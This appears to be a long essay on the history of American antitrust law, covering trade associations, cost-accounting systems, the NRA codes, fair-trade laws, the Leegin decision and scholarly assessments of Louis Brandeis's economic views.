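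In *Sugar Institute, Inc. v. United States* (1936), the Supreme Court accepted that competitors may cooperate to end abuses, including legal ones. It did not object to refiners announcing prices in advance, an old custom in the sugar trade, and it refused to confine publicity to completed sales. It objected to the requirement that refiners adhere to the prices they announced. Without that requirement, a refiner who had announced a price of five cents a pound could offer 4.9 cents to a grocer who was about to buy elsewhere. Under the Institute's rules, he had to offer 4.9 cents publicly to everyone, and his competitors could match it at once. The Court also ordered the refiners to stop withholding statistics in which buyers had a legitimate interest.

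This ruling changed the significance of Eddy's distinction between past and future prices. After 1936 competitors could lawfully announce future prices if each remained free to depart from them, at least in a trade where such announcements were customary. The hardwood mills had lost even though most of their reports described completed sales. Brandeis's own criteria, openness to buyers and freedom from coercion, fit the sugar decision fairly well.

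Genesove and Mullin (2001), in *Rules, Communication, and Collusion*, compare detailed notes on the refiners' weekly meetings with what theories of collusion predict. They conclude that the Institute raised prices without fixing them. Their companion chapter, *The Sugar Institute Learns to Organize Information Exchange*, adds that the Institute never set production quotas or market shares either. The Institute standardized the terms of sale so that members could see price cuts. This explains the rules about freight and warehouses, since a refiner who charges the official price but includes free storage has cut his price in a way competitors cannot easily see.

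The members also used the meetings to interpret their rules, agree on changes that would profit them all, explain actions that might look like cheating and decide whether someone had cheated. Levenstein and Suslow likewise found in modern international cartels that the same exchange of information can serve more than one purpose in collusion. In the simple model, firms never cheat if the punishment is severe enough, and one proven violation ends the arrangement for good. Some sugar refiners did cheat, and the others retaliated only mildly. Because the refiners could talk, they could treat a violation as a dispute to settle.

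The study covers only one cartel, and the notes record only what participants chose to write down. The records show how the refiners used their meetings more clearly than how much extra consumers paid, because nobody knows what sugar would have cost without the Institute. The sugar trade was also easy to monitor, with fifteen sellers and a nearly uniform product. The hardwood association had 365 members, which sold many species and grades of lumber at visibly different prices, so the findings justify the Court's suspicion of the sugar refiners better than its ruling against the hardwood mills.

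## Government-sponsored industry codes, 1914–1935

The sugar refiners wrote their rules in private and learned only in 1936 which rules were illegal. Many industries wanted a federal agency to review their plans in advance. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) helped somewhat by teaching manufacturers to keep better accounts and later by approving rules of conduct that industries had drafted. In 1933 the government gave industry codes the force of law, even against firms that had never agreed to them.

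### The printers' cost system

Edward Hurley, a former tool manufacturer who chaired the FTC in 1916, blamed price wars largely on bad bookkeeping. Schneiberg and Berk (2010), in *From Categorical Imperative to Learning by Categories*, describe his complaint that manufacturers did not know which of their products made money. A firm with six products might sell three at a loss, believing that they helped to pay the rent. A small competitor that made only one of those three could not survive at that price. Hurley expected the larger firm to raise the price or drop the product once it knew the true cost, so better accounts would protect the small firm without any agreement between the two. In 1916 the FTC set up a department to review and publish industries' cost systems. Berk (2009), in *The Origins of an Ambiguous Federal Trade Commission*, traces such work to Brandeis's idea that a commission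 could cultivate better competition as well as police it.

Small firms made the same mistake, as an official of the box makers' association explained. Suppose plain boxes cost a maker 4 cents each and printed ones 8 cents. He knows only that his boxes cost 6 cents on average, so he bids 7 cents apiece on an order for 1,000 of each. The buyer takes the printed boxes from him and gets the plain ones elsewhere for 5 cents. The maker loses $10 on an order he thought was profitable.

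Commercial printers began working on the problem before the FTC existed. They discussed price-fixing when they met in New York in 1909, but their cartels had failed so badly that they set up a commission on costs instead. The United Typothetae of America, the national association of printing employers, took over the work two years later. Its main tool was a monthly worksheet called Form 9-H. Each column stood for a department or a machine, and each row for a type of expense, such as wages or rent. A printer could label some columns himself to find out whether a small press handled business cards more cheaply than a large one. One printer discovered that he was losing over $300 a year on ink.

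Printers sent their figures to the association, which returned industry averages for each department. These reports were safer than the hardwood mills' plan because they gave averages without names and covered costs rather than sales.

By the early 1920s, a third of American commercial printers used the system, according to Berk's *From Collective Action to Collaborative Learning* (2009). He credits the system with ending cutthroat pricing in many cities, tripling productivity and leaving the industry more fragmented. If he is right, printing is strong evidence for Brandeis's program, since small firms cooperated, became more efficient and stayed independent. But productivity might have risen for other reasons, and the end of cutthroat pricing may have meant higher prices for customers. One printer told his colleagues that the system would probably lose them business but still raise their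 profits, because they would turn down unprofitable work or charge more for it.

Average costs can also substitute for a price agreement. Suppose an hour of press time costs three printers $1.80, $2.00 and $2.20. If each adds 25 percent to his own cost, they charge $2.25, $2.50 and $2.75. If each adds 25 percent to the average, they all charge $2.50, and customers of the cheapest printer pay 25 cents more an hour. Charles Stevenson, a cost accountant who advised several associations, defended pricing from the average by arguing that efficient firms would earn extra profits, inefficient ones would have to modernize or close, and the average would gradually fall. But under ordinary competition, the cheapest printer could pass on his savings immediately. The government had accused the flooring makers of much the same practice in *Maple Flooring* but could not prove a current agreement.

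### Counting the associations

Berk and Schneiberg (2005), in *Varieties in Capitalism, Varieties of Association*, examined how common such systems were. They combined archival research with data on 344 industries to look for "developmental associations", their term for associations that helped members experiment and become more productive instead of controlling prices. In a full system, members discussed a common vocabulary for costs, adapted the categories to their own plants, compared themselves with industry averages and regularly revised the scheme.

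| Involvement by 1925 | Associations | Industries | Share of 344 industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least joined the discussions | 246 | 95 | 28% |
| Adopted a cost system in some form | 74 | 46 | 13% |
| Adopted a full system | 34 | 21 | 6% |

Schneiberg and Berk round the top figure to 30 percent and emphasize it, but an association that sent someone to a meeting may have changed nothing. The 6 percent figure is a better measure of how far the movement got. Even so, it measures how many associations had a system, not how many firms used one, and members of an association that adopted all four elements could still price from the average. Much of the testimony that Schneiberg and Berk quote also comes from association officials speaking at conferences held to promote cost accounting.

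The count undermines the view that associations were merely failed cartels. Many associations asked members to estimate the cost of the same standard product, and their estimates differed by 139 percent in printing and 250 percent in drugs. Firms with such different estimates had something to learn from one another, whatever else they hoped to gain.

### Hoover's Department of Commerce

Herbert Hoover, the Secretary of Commerce from 1921 to 1928, promoted voluntary cooperation through trade associations on a larger scale. Historians call his approach associationalism. His department published trade statistics and brought manufacturers together to agree on standard sizes. Makers of paving bricks, for example, reduced their varieties from 66 to 11.

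Kirat and Marty connect this enthusiasm for coordination to the First World War, when the War Industries Board organized production with large companies and the government suspended antitrust enforcement. Hoover wanted to continue the exchange of information in peacetime, but without the compulsion. Publishing the statistics also met one of Brandeis's conditions, because buyers could read them too.

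The hardwood decision of December 1921 threatened all this. In February 1922, in a letter that Carrott cites, Hoover asked Attorney General Harry Daugherty which activities were still legal. Daugherty replied that most of those on Hoover's list looked lawful unless associations used them to restrict output or raise prices, but he reserved the right to sue. Hoover could encourage an association, but like the FTC he could not protect it, and he had no power to punish one that misused the figures.

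### How a trade practice conference worked

The FTC developed a more formal procedure, the trade practice conference, at which an industry drew up rules of conduct under the Commission's supervision. It began in 1919 and by the late 1920s worked roughly as follows:

1. An industry, usually through its association, applied for a conference and described the practices it wanted to stop.
2. If the FTC thought a conference would serve the public, it invited the industry, including firms outside the association. A commissioner normally presided.
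3. The firms debated and voted on resolutions.
4. The FTC approved, reworded or rejected each resolution, and sorted those it kept into two groups.
5. It published the rules and asked companies to accept them.

Makers of doors, window frames and other millwork met in Chicago in May 1928. According to *Federal Trade Commission Re-Words and Re-Groups Trade Practice Rules of Millwork Industry*, the firms present represented more than 85 percent of the industry by volume. They adopted eighteen resolutions, some of which the FTC then rewrote.

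Group I covered conduct that the Commission considered already illegal, such as bribing a customer's purchasing agent. If a company broke a Group I rule, the FTC could bring an ordinary complaint, whether or not the company had attended the conference. Group II contained the industry's own ideas of good practice, such as using a uniform cost system. A monograph for the Temporary National Economic Committee, a later federal inquiry into economic concentration, classifies these rules as advisory and optional. Neither group created new law. The FTC Act stated that no Commission order relieved anyone of liability under the antitrust acts. The Commission's approval of a voluntary rule gave no more protection than an order.

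The Federal Trade Commission (1930) reported a record 57 conferences in the year to June 1930, for industries that included sled making and Maine sardine packing. Customers had no vote on the resolutions. The commission took about six weeks to act on the rules for knit underwear and almost ten months for metal lath. It spent about $35,000 on conferences the following year, less than 2 percent of its total spending. It had 34 economists for all its work, so it must have depended heavily on each industry to explain its own trade.

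The Federal Trade Commission (1931) then announced that it had finished reconsidering the rules and had withdrawn its approval from a number of them. Its decisions that year, on both new and old rules, affected close to 100 trade groups. The historian Robert Himmelberg attributes the withdrawals largely to the Department of Justice, which objected that the Commission was endorsing rules that helped industries control prices.

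A rule against selling below cost shows the danger. If an industry defines cost as its average, $2.00 an hour, a printer whose own cost is $1.80 breaks the rule by charging $1.95, even though he makes a profit. The rule looks like a ban on predatory pricing but sets a minimum price. The FTC could prevent this by condemning only sales below a firm's own cost that were meant to injure a competitor, but many associations wanted the broader rule. The retreat convinced them that they needed a statute.

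Congress had already given exporters an antitrust exemption in the Webb-Pomerene Act of 1918, which covered associations engaged solely in export trade and required them to file papers with the FTC. Unlike FTC approval, the exemption bound courts. It was also politically easy, because any overcharge fell on foreign buyers. By June 1930 there were 57 of these associations, and the exports they handled had risen from $476 million in 1928 to $724 million in 1929.

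### The coal producers' agency

In *Appalachian Coals v. United States* (1933), the Supreme Court gave depressed industries some hope of relief without a new statute. The soft-coal mines could produce over 700 million tons a year, while demand had fallen below 500 million. Mines also had to sell what they called distress coal for whatever they could get. This was coal in sizes that had no buyer, produced when a mine broke coal to fill an order for another size.

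In response, 137 producers in Virginia, West Virginia, Kentucky and Tennessee set up a joint agency to sell all their coal. The agency would get the best price it could and divide the orders among the producers if it could not sell everything. The producers would no longer compete with one another on price, so the plan went well beyond an exchange of information.

Their market share depended on how broadly one defined the market. They had mined about 12 percent of the soft coal produced east of the Mississippi in 1929, but between 54 and 74 percent of the coal in and around their own region, depending on which mines one counted. The 30 percent presumption in the bills Brandeis had supported in 1912 would have applied to them only under the narrower definition.

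The Court allowed the plan by eight votes to one, with Brandeis in the majority. Chief Justice Hughes accepted that the producers wanted to end harmful practices. He found that they could not control prices, because other coalfields had plenty of unused capacity and could ship to the same customers. He also saw no good reason to condemn a joint agency when a merger of the same mines might have been legal. Weston points out that the Court used precedents about merged companies to judge a loose combination, a comparison Brandeis had wanted in the hardwood case. The agency had not yet started work, so Hughes left the trial court free to intervene if the agency turned out to harm competition.

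The last condition provided supervision after the fact, which the FTC's approval of rules did not. But a judge would have found it hard to know what coal would have cost without the selling agency. The decision is hard to reconcile with Brandeis's conditions for cooperation, because the members gave up setting their own prices. The Depression probably influenced the result, and in 1940 the Court read the case narrowly in *Socony-Vacuum*.

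### The Recovery Act codes

In 1931 Gerard Swope, the president of General Electric, proposed that trade associations coordinate whole industries under federal supervision. Kirat and Marty stress that the associations would have been immune from antitrust suits and that their decisions would have bound every company in the industry. Hoover, by then president, had spent the 1920s promoting associations, but he rejected the plan because he would not accept compulsion.

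The National Industrial Recovery Act, which Franklin Roosevelt signed in June 1933, let trade associations submit codes of fair competition for the president's approval. Each code had to include labor standards, including a minimum wage and maximum hours. Conduct that complied with an approved code was exempt from the antitrust laws. Violating a code was a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $500 for each day of the violation.

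An association drafted a code and negotiated it with the National Recovery Administration (NRA), a new agency under General Hugh Johnson. The NRA held a hearing and consulted advisory boards for industry, labor and consumers. A code authority, usually made up mostly of industry members, then administered the code. The government approved more than 500 codes in under two years. Officials who depended on industry for information could not check so many proposals carefully, and consumers had much less influence than the associations. Many codes provided for minimum prices, restrictions on selling below cost, or open-price filing with a waiting period before a price cut took effect. The cotton textile code limited how many hours a week mills could run their machines.

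The hardwood association had no practical way to punish a mill that sold too cheaply, but an industry with a code could call on the courts. In 1934 a New Jersey court jailed Jacob Maged, a Jersey City tailor, for pressing a suit for 35 cents when his industry's code, enforced under state law, required 40. Maged was the kind of independent proprietor that Brandeis wanted to protect. If a voluntary association had set the price, he could have ignored it and kept his shop open.

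The act forbade codes designed to "eliminate or oppress small enterprises", but its safeguards did not work well. Steel companies voted on their industry's code in proportion to their sales, so the largest could outvote the rest. After many complaints, Roosevelt appointed a review board under the lawyer Clarence Darrow. It reported in 1934 that large companies dominated most of the codes it had examined. Johnson dismissed the report as biased, and Darrow's board did work hastily and rely heavily on complainants. Small firms also disagreed about the codes. Many independent druggists and grocers liked rules against price-cutting by chain stores. But small manufacturers often survived by charging less or paying lower wages than better-known rivals, and a uniform code prevented both.

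Economists agree more about the codes' effect on competition than about their effect on the whole economy. In *Cementing the Case for Collusion under the National Recovery Administration*, Chicu, Vickers and Ziebarth (2013) found that before the codes, a cement plant's price tended to be higher when its nearest neighbor had higher costs, as one would expect if the two competed. Under the codes this relationship disappeared, which suggests that plants had stopped responding to local competition. But cement was a standardized product with few sellers in each area. In trades with many dissimilar firms, violations became so common that by 1934 the NRA was struggling to enforce its codes.

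Industrial production rose steeply between March and July 1933, then fell as codes took effect. This is weak evidence against the codes, because manufacturers had rushed to produce goods before wages went up. Cole and Ohanian's *New Deal Policies and the Persistence of the Great Depression* (2004) uses an economic model to estimate the longer-term effect. It attributes about 60 percent of the gap between actual output and its earlier trend to policies that raised prices and wages above competitive levels. That estimate includes labor policies that outlasted the codes, so it does not isolate the codes' effect. Eggertsson's *Was the New Deal Contractionary?* (2012) reaches the opposite conclusion. In his model, higher prices helped because interest rates were near zero and expected deflation was discouraging spending. Even if he is right, his argument supports such codes only in that kind of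 emergency.

### *Schechter* and Brandeis's vote

The Schechter brothers ran a poultry slaughterhouse in Brooklyn. Prosecutors charged them with breaking the code for New York's live poultry trade, including by underpaying workers and letting customers choose individual chickens from a coop. In *Schechter Poultry Corporation v. United States* (May 1935), the Supreme Court unanimously threw out their convictions. It held that Congress had given the president almost unlimited power to make law through the codes, and that the brothers' local sales were outside federal authority over interstate commerce.

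The government had defended the associations' role by arguing that people in a trade knew its problems best. Hughes answered that Congress could not hand its lawmaking power to private groups on that ground, and called such a delegation "unknown to our law". He contrasted the codes with the FTC's procedure, in which the Commission had to bring a specific complaint, hear evidence and defend its order before a court. Congress could still exempt a defined form of cooperation from the antitrust laws, as it had done for exporters.

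Brandeis joined the opinion and did not write separately. His views on the codes are known mostly from other people's reports. Thomas Corcoran, a lawyer who advised Roosevelt, recalled that Brandeis summoned him after the decision and told him it was "the end of this business of centralization". According to Corcoran, Brandeis wanted the president to know that the Court would not let the government centralize everything.

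The codes contained several things Brandeis had supported, including open prices and limits on loss leaders. Kirat and Marty argue that he objected to the coercion, and that the associations he had in mind did not resemble a government-backed cartel run for large companies. This fits his record well, as he had defended the hardwood mills partly because each remained free to ignore the association's advice, a freedom Maged did not have.

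After *Schechter*, the FTC went back to voluntary conferences. Roosevelt's administration turned to vigorous antitrust enforcement in his second term, but by then many states had passed laws that let manufacturers set retail prices.

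## Fair-trade laws and their effect on prices, 1931–2007

Independent druggists did more than any other group to win these laws. Edna Gleason, a pharmacist who owned three drugstores in Stockton, California, was one of their leaders. She worried more about "pineboards" than about the big chains. Pineboards were discount outlets that rented cheap premises, employed untrained clerks and sold well-known brands for less than even the chains did. When one called Kut-Price opened in Stockton in 1927, Gleason organized the town's merchants to open a no-frills discount drugstore of their own. By October she had bought out Kut-Price and sold off its stock. Brandeis had asked Congress to ban a quite similar tactic, cutting prices in a single town to get rid of a local rival.

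### How the druggists got their law

In 1929 Gleason and W. Bruce Philip, a San Francisco pharmacist and lawyer, helped merge California's two druggists' associations. The new association published monthly price lists and pressed manufacturers to set minimum retail prices. Druggists reported discounters and expected manufacturers to stop supplying them. But the discounters bought their stock in Chicago and New York to avoid wholesalers who required price contracts.

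Gleason and Philip then surveyed more than 1,200 druggists, collected their complaints and lobbied the legislature, which passed the California Fair Trade Act in 1931. The act allowed the maker of a trademarked product to set the resale price by contract if the product was in open competition with similar goods. That condition came from the same idea as Brandeis's distinction between an independent producer and a trust. The company that had lost the *Dr. Miles* case in 1911 opened a California branch and sent out more than 4,000 contracts.

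In 1933 California amended its fair-trade law with a nonsigner clause, which bound retailers who had not signed a price contract. If one druggist signed a contract to sell a tonic for a dollar, every other store in the state that knew of the contract had to charge a dollar too. A competing druggist could sue a store that charged less, without waiting for the manufacturer to act. Brandeis had defended prices that dealers agreed to, but the nonsigner clause took away the dealer's choice, much as the Recovery Act codes did.

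Other states copied California's law in a hurry. Shepard (1978) notes in *The Economic Effects of Repealing Fair Trade Laws* that few held hearings and most reproduced misprints from the California text.

### Taxes on chains and limits on discounts

States also passed laws aimed directly at chain stores. A 1931 Florida law charged a per-store license fee that rose with the number of stores in the chain and was higher still if the chain operated in more than one county. In *Liggett v. Lee* (1933), the Supreme Court allowed the fee to rise with the number of stores but struck down the extra charge for operating in more than one county.

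Brandeis dissented, writing that states had once limited how much capital a corporation could hold, and had given up those limits mainly because companies could get easier charters elsewhere. He called this a race "not of diligence but of laxity". He reasoned that since a state did not have to let corporations do business at all, it could charge them more for being large. If the people of Florida believed that chains concentrated wealth and turned independent shopkeepers into employees, they could use a tax to resist this. Brandeis said that the Court should not decide whether the tax was wise. He added that Americans who wanted to escape corporate control could choose "the way of co-operation", and that legislatures could favor cooperatives over ordinary companies.

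The bills Brandeis supported in 1912 set no limit on a firm's own growth, so his dissent would have given legislatures more power over size than he had asked Congress to use then. The Florida tax was a crude use of that power because it was based on the number of stores, so a chain of ten small shops could owe more than one enormous department store.

The Robinson-Patman Act of 1936 restricted the discounts that suppliers could give chains. A coffee roaster that charged a chain 20 cents a pound and a corner grocer 22 cents now broke the law if the difference might injure competition. The roaster could defend the lower price by showing that the chain was cheaper to supply or that a competitor had offered the chain the same deal. Unlike a fair-trade law, the act left the chain free to resell the coffee at any price. But a roaster that feared a lawsuit could end the discount, which would raise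 the chain's costs without lowering the grocer's. F. M. Scherer, a chief economist at the Federal Trade Commission, later testified that enforcement had done little to help efficient small firms survive and had sometimes been counterproductive, according to *Reform or Repeal of the Robinson-Patman Act*.

### *Old Dearborn* to repeal

The Supreme Court upheld the nonsigner clause in *Old Dearborn v. Seagram* (1936), a case about whiskey in Illinois. George Sutherland, who had lectured on price maintenance in 1920, wrote the opinion. He reasoned that a dealer who buys a bottle owns the whiskey but not the reputation of the brand, so the dealer could charge any price if he removed the label. This addressed the objection in *Dr. Miles* that an owner may resell his goods at any price, although few customers would buy unlabeled whiskey.

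State laws could not protect contracts in interstate trade from the Sherman Act. Congress protected some of them in 1937 with the Miller-Tydings Act, which it attached to a spending bill over President Roosevelt's objections. The act exempted minimum resale prices in states that allowed them, for branded goods in "free and open competition" with similar goods. It did not protect price agreements between manufacturers or between retailers. Congress left out the earlier proposal that sellers file their prices with the FTC, so no federal official would regularly see how many competing brands had the same margin.

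In *Schwegmann v. Calvert* (1951), the Supreme Court ruled that the exemption covered only agreements, so it did not extend to a New Orleans supermarket that had refused to sign one. Congress restored the nonsigner clause a year later with the McGuire Act. At the peak, 46 states had fair-trade laws.

Support faded soon afterwards. In 1955 a committee of 61 lawyers, professors and economists urged Congress to repeal both federal acts, as Time reported. General Electric, Westinghouse and Eastman Kodak stopped setting retail prices between 1956 and 1958. By 1975 the laws' defenders were mostly manufacturers such as Magnavox and the bicycle maker Schwinn, while the Smaller Business Association of New England opposed them. Fifteen states repealed their fair-trade laws that year, leaving 21 with such laws. Jim Cannon, a White House adviser, recommended repeal to President Gerald Ford in *HR6971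 Consumer Goods Pricing Act of 1975* (Cannon 1975), and Ford signed the bill on December 12.

### Comparing prices

The House and Senate reports on the bill, both in Cannon's file, rely heavily on a 1956 Justice Department study. Officials compared the prices of 119 fair-traded items in places with and without the laws. Shoppers in places without the laws paid 19 percent less on average, or $8.10 for an item that cost $10 where the laws applied. The gap averaged 27 percent on 77 of the items. If both figures are simple averages, the other 42 items differed by only about 4 percent, so 27 percent overstates the effect on fair-traded goods in general.

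The study compared identical branded goods, so differences in quality cannot explain the result. But shops in states without the law may have had lower rent or offered less service, which might explain it. Few states lacked such laws in the early 1950s, so the comparison group was also small and perhaps unusual.

Estimates of what consumers lost each year ranged from $1.2 billion to $6.5 billion. Much of the spread comes from uncertainty about how much of retail sales came from goods with fixed prices. For every $100 billion of retail sales, a saving of 19 percent on these goods would be worth $760 million if they made up 4 percent of sales and $1.9 billion if they made up 10 percent. The highest estimate was Shepard's, from before repeal, and afterwards he put the saving at $1 billion to $2 billion.

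The later figure comes from a survey of 62 Sacramento stores that recorded the prices of 153 fair-traded products in December 1975 and again a year later. Those prices rose about 2 percent, while the national consumer price index rose 4.8 percent. Shepard reports the gap as 7 percent in his text, but the figures in his table imply less than three points. Television prices fell 11.6 percent, while dinnerware prices rose more than the index. The survey followed the same goods over time, which the 1956 study did not. But it covered only one city, with no similar city for comparison, and fewer than half of the stores Shepard approached replied.

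Shepard also compared changes in metropolitan price indexes from December 1975 to February 1976. Clothing prices rose by 0.73 percent in states with fair-trade laws and by 1.76 percent elsewhere. He treated January 1 as the date of repeal, but the federal act did not take effect until March, 90 days after Ford signed it. The difference must therefore come from state repeals, stores that cut prices early, or something unrelated.

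His most useful finding is that self-described discounters cut the prices of fair-traded goods by about 11 percentage points more than other stores, while chains as a group cut no more than independents. One chain manager said he had abandoned headquarters' price list to keep up with local independents. Price floors had therefore restrained low-cost independents as well as chains.

### Did the laws save small shops?

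The Senate report cited business failures in 1972 as evidence that fair-trade laws did not protect small firms. States with nonsigner clauses had 35.9 failures per 10,000 firms, states with weaker fair-trade laws had 32.2, and states without fair-trade laws had 23.3. Between 1956 and 1972, the number of small retail stores grew 32 percent faster in states without the laws. An older study by Stewart Lee of Geneva College found more small-business failures in fair-trade states between 1933 and 1958.

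These comparisons make it unlikely that the laws strongly protected small shops, but they do not prove that the laws hurt them. The 1972 figures cover all kinds of firms, including factories and builders. States with many struggling shopkeepers may have been the most likely to keep the laws. A guaranteed margin can also attract new shops, some of which then fail, so many shops can survive even where the failure rate is high.

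Shepard's figures from before and after repeal help a little:

| Business failures per 100,000 people | States with fair-trade laws | Other states |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 5.11 | 2.78 |
| 1976 | 4.44 | 2.26 |

In 1976, after repeal, the failure rate in the former fair-trade states was still almost double the rate elsewhere. One year is a short test, but this suggests that those states differed in other ways, since repeal should eventually have closed the gap if the laws had caused most of the extra failures. When Shepard instead averaged each state's percentage change in the number of failures, he found that failures rose 3.4 percent in fair-trade states and fell 7.6 percent elsewhere, which is some evidence that the laws had been keeping weak firms open. However, only about half of the failures were in retailing, and the national mix of large and small retail bankruptcies hardly changed.

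Almost half of the Sacramento retailers said that small shops nearby had lost sales or profits since repeal. Even so, at least 60 percent did not want the laws back. The Senate report also cited a 1969 study of Britain, which found that small retailers had not been driven out in the four years after repeal there.

### Why the Supreme Court changed the rule

After 1975 resale price maintenance was again illegal per se throughout the country. The Supreme Court ended that rule by five votes to four in *Leegin Creative Leather Products, Inc. v. PSKS, Inc.* (2007). Leegin sold Brighton belts and handbags through more than 5,000 stores, most of them small boutiques. It stopped supplying Kay's Kloset, a shop in Texas, because the shop had marked the brand down by 20 percent. Brighton had once provided 40 to 50 percent of the shop's profits. The shop sued and won almost $4 million, including tripled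 damages, but the Court reversed the judgment.

Justice Anthony Kennedy's main argument was that a price floor can pay for service. A shop might buy a camera for $70, spend $10 on rent and other costs, and spend $15 showing customers how it works. It has to charge $95, while a discounter that skips the demonstration can charge $80. Customers can then learn about the camera in the first shop and buy it from the discounter, which economists call free riding. The first shop will eventually stop giving demonstrations, and people who needed one will not buy the camera. With a floor of $95, the discounter has no price advantage, so the shops compete on service. Customers who already understand the camera are worse off, because they pay $15 for a demonstration they do not need.

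Kennedy added that a new manufacturer may need guaranteed margins to persuade shops to promote an unknown brand. He also argued that a manufacturer normally wants its retailers to keep their margins low, since high retail prices reduce its sales. A manufacturer that sets a minimum retail price therefore probably expects something useful in return.

Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting, accepted that free riding happens but asked how often it is serious enough to matter. Companies had kept selling complicated equipment and expensive perfume for almost a century while price floors were illegal. He also doubted that judges could tell whether a manufacturer or its dealers had wanted the floor. The facts of the case support some of his skepticism. Klein (2021) points out that Leegin apparently cut off Kay's Kloset only because of its prices, not because it provided too little service. Klein notes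 that economists have other theories for such cases, including one Kennedy cited, in which customers trust a brand because a reputable shop carries it, and discounters benefit from that shop's reputation without paying for it.

Breyer used the 1956 comparison to argue that price maintenance had raised prices by 19 to 27 percent. He estimated that a return to fair-trade conditions would cost a family of four $750 to $1,000 a year, according to a press report reposted by robalini (2007). The American Antitrust Institute (2007), which favors stricter enforcement, notes that this estimate assumes prices would rise as much as they had under the old laws. The estimate also depends on how many goods would have fixed prices. The press report mentions 10 percent of consumer purchases, while estimates cited by the majority run from 4 to 10 percent. At 4 percent, the cost would be $300 to $400.

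Kennedy did not deny that prices might rise, but he replied that advertising and better materials raise prices too, and that a higher price does not by itself prove harm to competition. He relied partly on studies of lawsuits and FTC cases, most of which showed no sign of collusion among dealers. Breyer answered that plaintiffs had no reason to allege collusion when the price contract was already illegal.

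Economists supplied the arguments that won in 2007, unlike the exemptions of the 1930s, which small-shop advocates had won. Both federal antitrust agencies supported the change, and the Court's docket, *No. 06-480* (2007), shows that a Justice Department lawyer argued on Leegin's side. New York's solicitor general argued for the discounter on behalf of a group of states. Kennedy flatly rejected the case for protecting small shops, calling it "foreign to the Sherman Act" and writing that the fair-trade laws had been designed to save inefficient retailers.

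Yet two of Kennedy's arguments closely resemble ones Brandeis made in 1913. Both men held that competition between brands limits what one manufacturer can charge, and that banning price contracts pushes manufacturers to open their own stores. Neither argument depends on a view about who should own the shops.

The decision did not make price floors automatically legal. Kennedy told judges to be more suspicious if retailers had asked for the floor, if many competing manufacturers used one, or if the firm behind it had market power. The druggists' campaign would have been suspect on the first ground and probably the second. Kennedy cited the power of the National Association of Retail Druggists to make manufacturers fix prices. The American Antitrust Institute pointed out that the old ban had helped manufacturers refuse when dealers demanded protection from discounters, and that they lost this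 help under the new rule.

### Prices after *Leegin*

Some states kept the per se rule under their own antitrust laws, which let economists compare states with different rules. Alexander MacKay and David Aron Smith of the University of Chicago used Nielsen sales data on 1,083 narrow product categories. They compared changes in price and quantity after 2007 in states that kept the per se rule with changes in states likely to follow *Leegin*, according to Truth on the Market's *Why the New Evidence on Minimum RPM Doesn’t Justify a Per Se* (2013), a critique of the study. Competition Policy International's *Why the New Evidence on Minimum Resale Price Maintenance Does Not Justify* reports that they found higher prices and lower sales where the law was looser.

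The drop in sales is more informative than the rise in prices. If price floors funded services that customers valued, people should have bought more despite the higher prices. The design is also better than the 1956 one because it compares changes over time, which removes lasting differences between states. But it classifies states by their law and does not show which products had a price floor. If prices also rose on products without one, something other than the floors caused the increase. The study could also miss part of the effect, because a manufacturer that sells nationally may avoid price floors everywhere as long as some states forbid them.

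## Historians' and economists' verdicts on Brandeis

Since the 1960s, historians and economists have argued over four claims that Brandeis usually made together: giant firms were inefficient, agreements among small firms could make those firms better producers, such agreements kept small firms from merging, and a democracy needed many independent owners. A reader can accept any one of these and reject the others, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others. Evidence that price floors made goods more expensive does not by itself refute Brandeis, who thought cheap goods could do a country more harm than good.

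### The efficiency of large firms

Thomas McCraw, a business historian at Harvard, made the best-known case against Brandeis in a 1981 essay and in *Prophets of Regulation* (1984), which won the Pulitzer Prize. *Men Who Made the Rules*, American Heritage's review of the book, endorses his verdict that Brandeis's economic assumptions were "fundamentally wrong". McCraw divided industries into a small "center", where large firms worked well, and a large "periphery", where they could not, and he thought Brandeis never saw the difference.

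The distinction is mostly about fixed costs. Suppose a steelworks costs $1 million a year to own, plus $10 for each ton it makes. At 50,000 tons a year its steel costs $30 a ton, and at 200,000 tons it costs $15. Its owner has good reason to buy mines and sales offices to keep the plant running at full capacity. A workshop with cheap tools and varied orders saves little by growing, so a merger of twenty workshops gains hardly anything except control over prices.

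McCraw's evidence included unpublished lectures on business law that Brandeis wrote in the 1890s for the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. John and Smith report in *Beyond the New Deal* that McCraw found Brandeis had confused mergers between competitors with purchases of suppliers and distributors, and center firms with peripheral ones. The lectures are weak evidence about Brandeis's thinking in 1912, because he wrote them before U.S. Steel existed and later explained to Congress why parts of a steel mill had to run around the clock. American Heritage's reviewer also overstates Brandeis's view in writing that he thought bigness was always bad. Berk cites testimony in which Brandeis expressed admiration for Ingersoll, Kellogg, Gillette and Andrew Carnegie.

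Adelstein (2016), in *The Last Autonomist*, makes the objection more convincingly because he relies on what Brandeis published. He reconstructs the argument roughly as follows:

1. One executive can oversee only so much, so beyond a modest size the costs of management outweigh the gains from growth.
2. Under fair competition, firms will therefore stop growing at a modest size.
3. A giant firm must have grown by unfair methods.
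4. If the law bans those methods, the giants will shrink, and the country will lose no efficiency.

This explains why Brandeis saw no need to cap a firm's growth. But the first step is false for some industries. Adelstein points out that many companies with expensive plants grew very large before 1911 without shutting out rivals. They kept growing for about sixty years under the rule of reason, then shrank or failed when technology and competition changed after 1970.

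Survival does not prove that a large firm has low costs, since U.S. Steel survived partly by controlling ore. The economic historian Gavin Wright made a similar point in his review of McCraw's book, writing that no rigorous body of research explained why large integrated firms had lasted. He also cited Lamoreaux's doubts about the economic case for the great mergers. He added that the modern corporation had settled into a stable form only in the 1920s and had begun to outgrow it in the 1960s, which means that if technology required that form, it did so for about forty years.

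The evidence on this claim is indirect, because it measures market shares, profits and survival, not what it costs firms of different sizes to make the same product. It supports Brandeis on many of the mergers of 1895–1904, since most of the merged firms soon lost market share. It does not support his claim as a general rule, and Carnegie's company is the clearest exception.

### Consumers and producers

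Robert Bork, then a law professor at Yale, was more interested in whom the law should serve than in the size of firms. In *The Rule of Reason and the Per Se Concept*, Bork (1965) argued that the law on agreements between competitors should have one aim, to satisfy consumers' wants. He thought Brandeis had written a rule for producers because he sympathized with small and perhaps inefficient traders.

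Bork relied mainly on the trial record of the Chicago grain case, which he argued did not support Brandeis's finthat the call rule had hardly affected prices or the volume of grain. He also argued that nobody could have shown how much grain would have arrived without the rule. The Board's witnesses had praised the rule in general terms. The government's lawyers did not press them on this testimony because they had persuaded the trial judge that it was legally irrelevant. Brandeis ruled that the untested testimony was relevant and accepted it.

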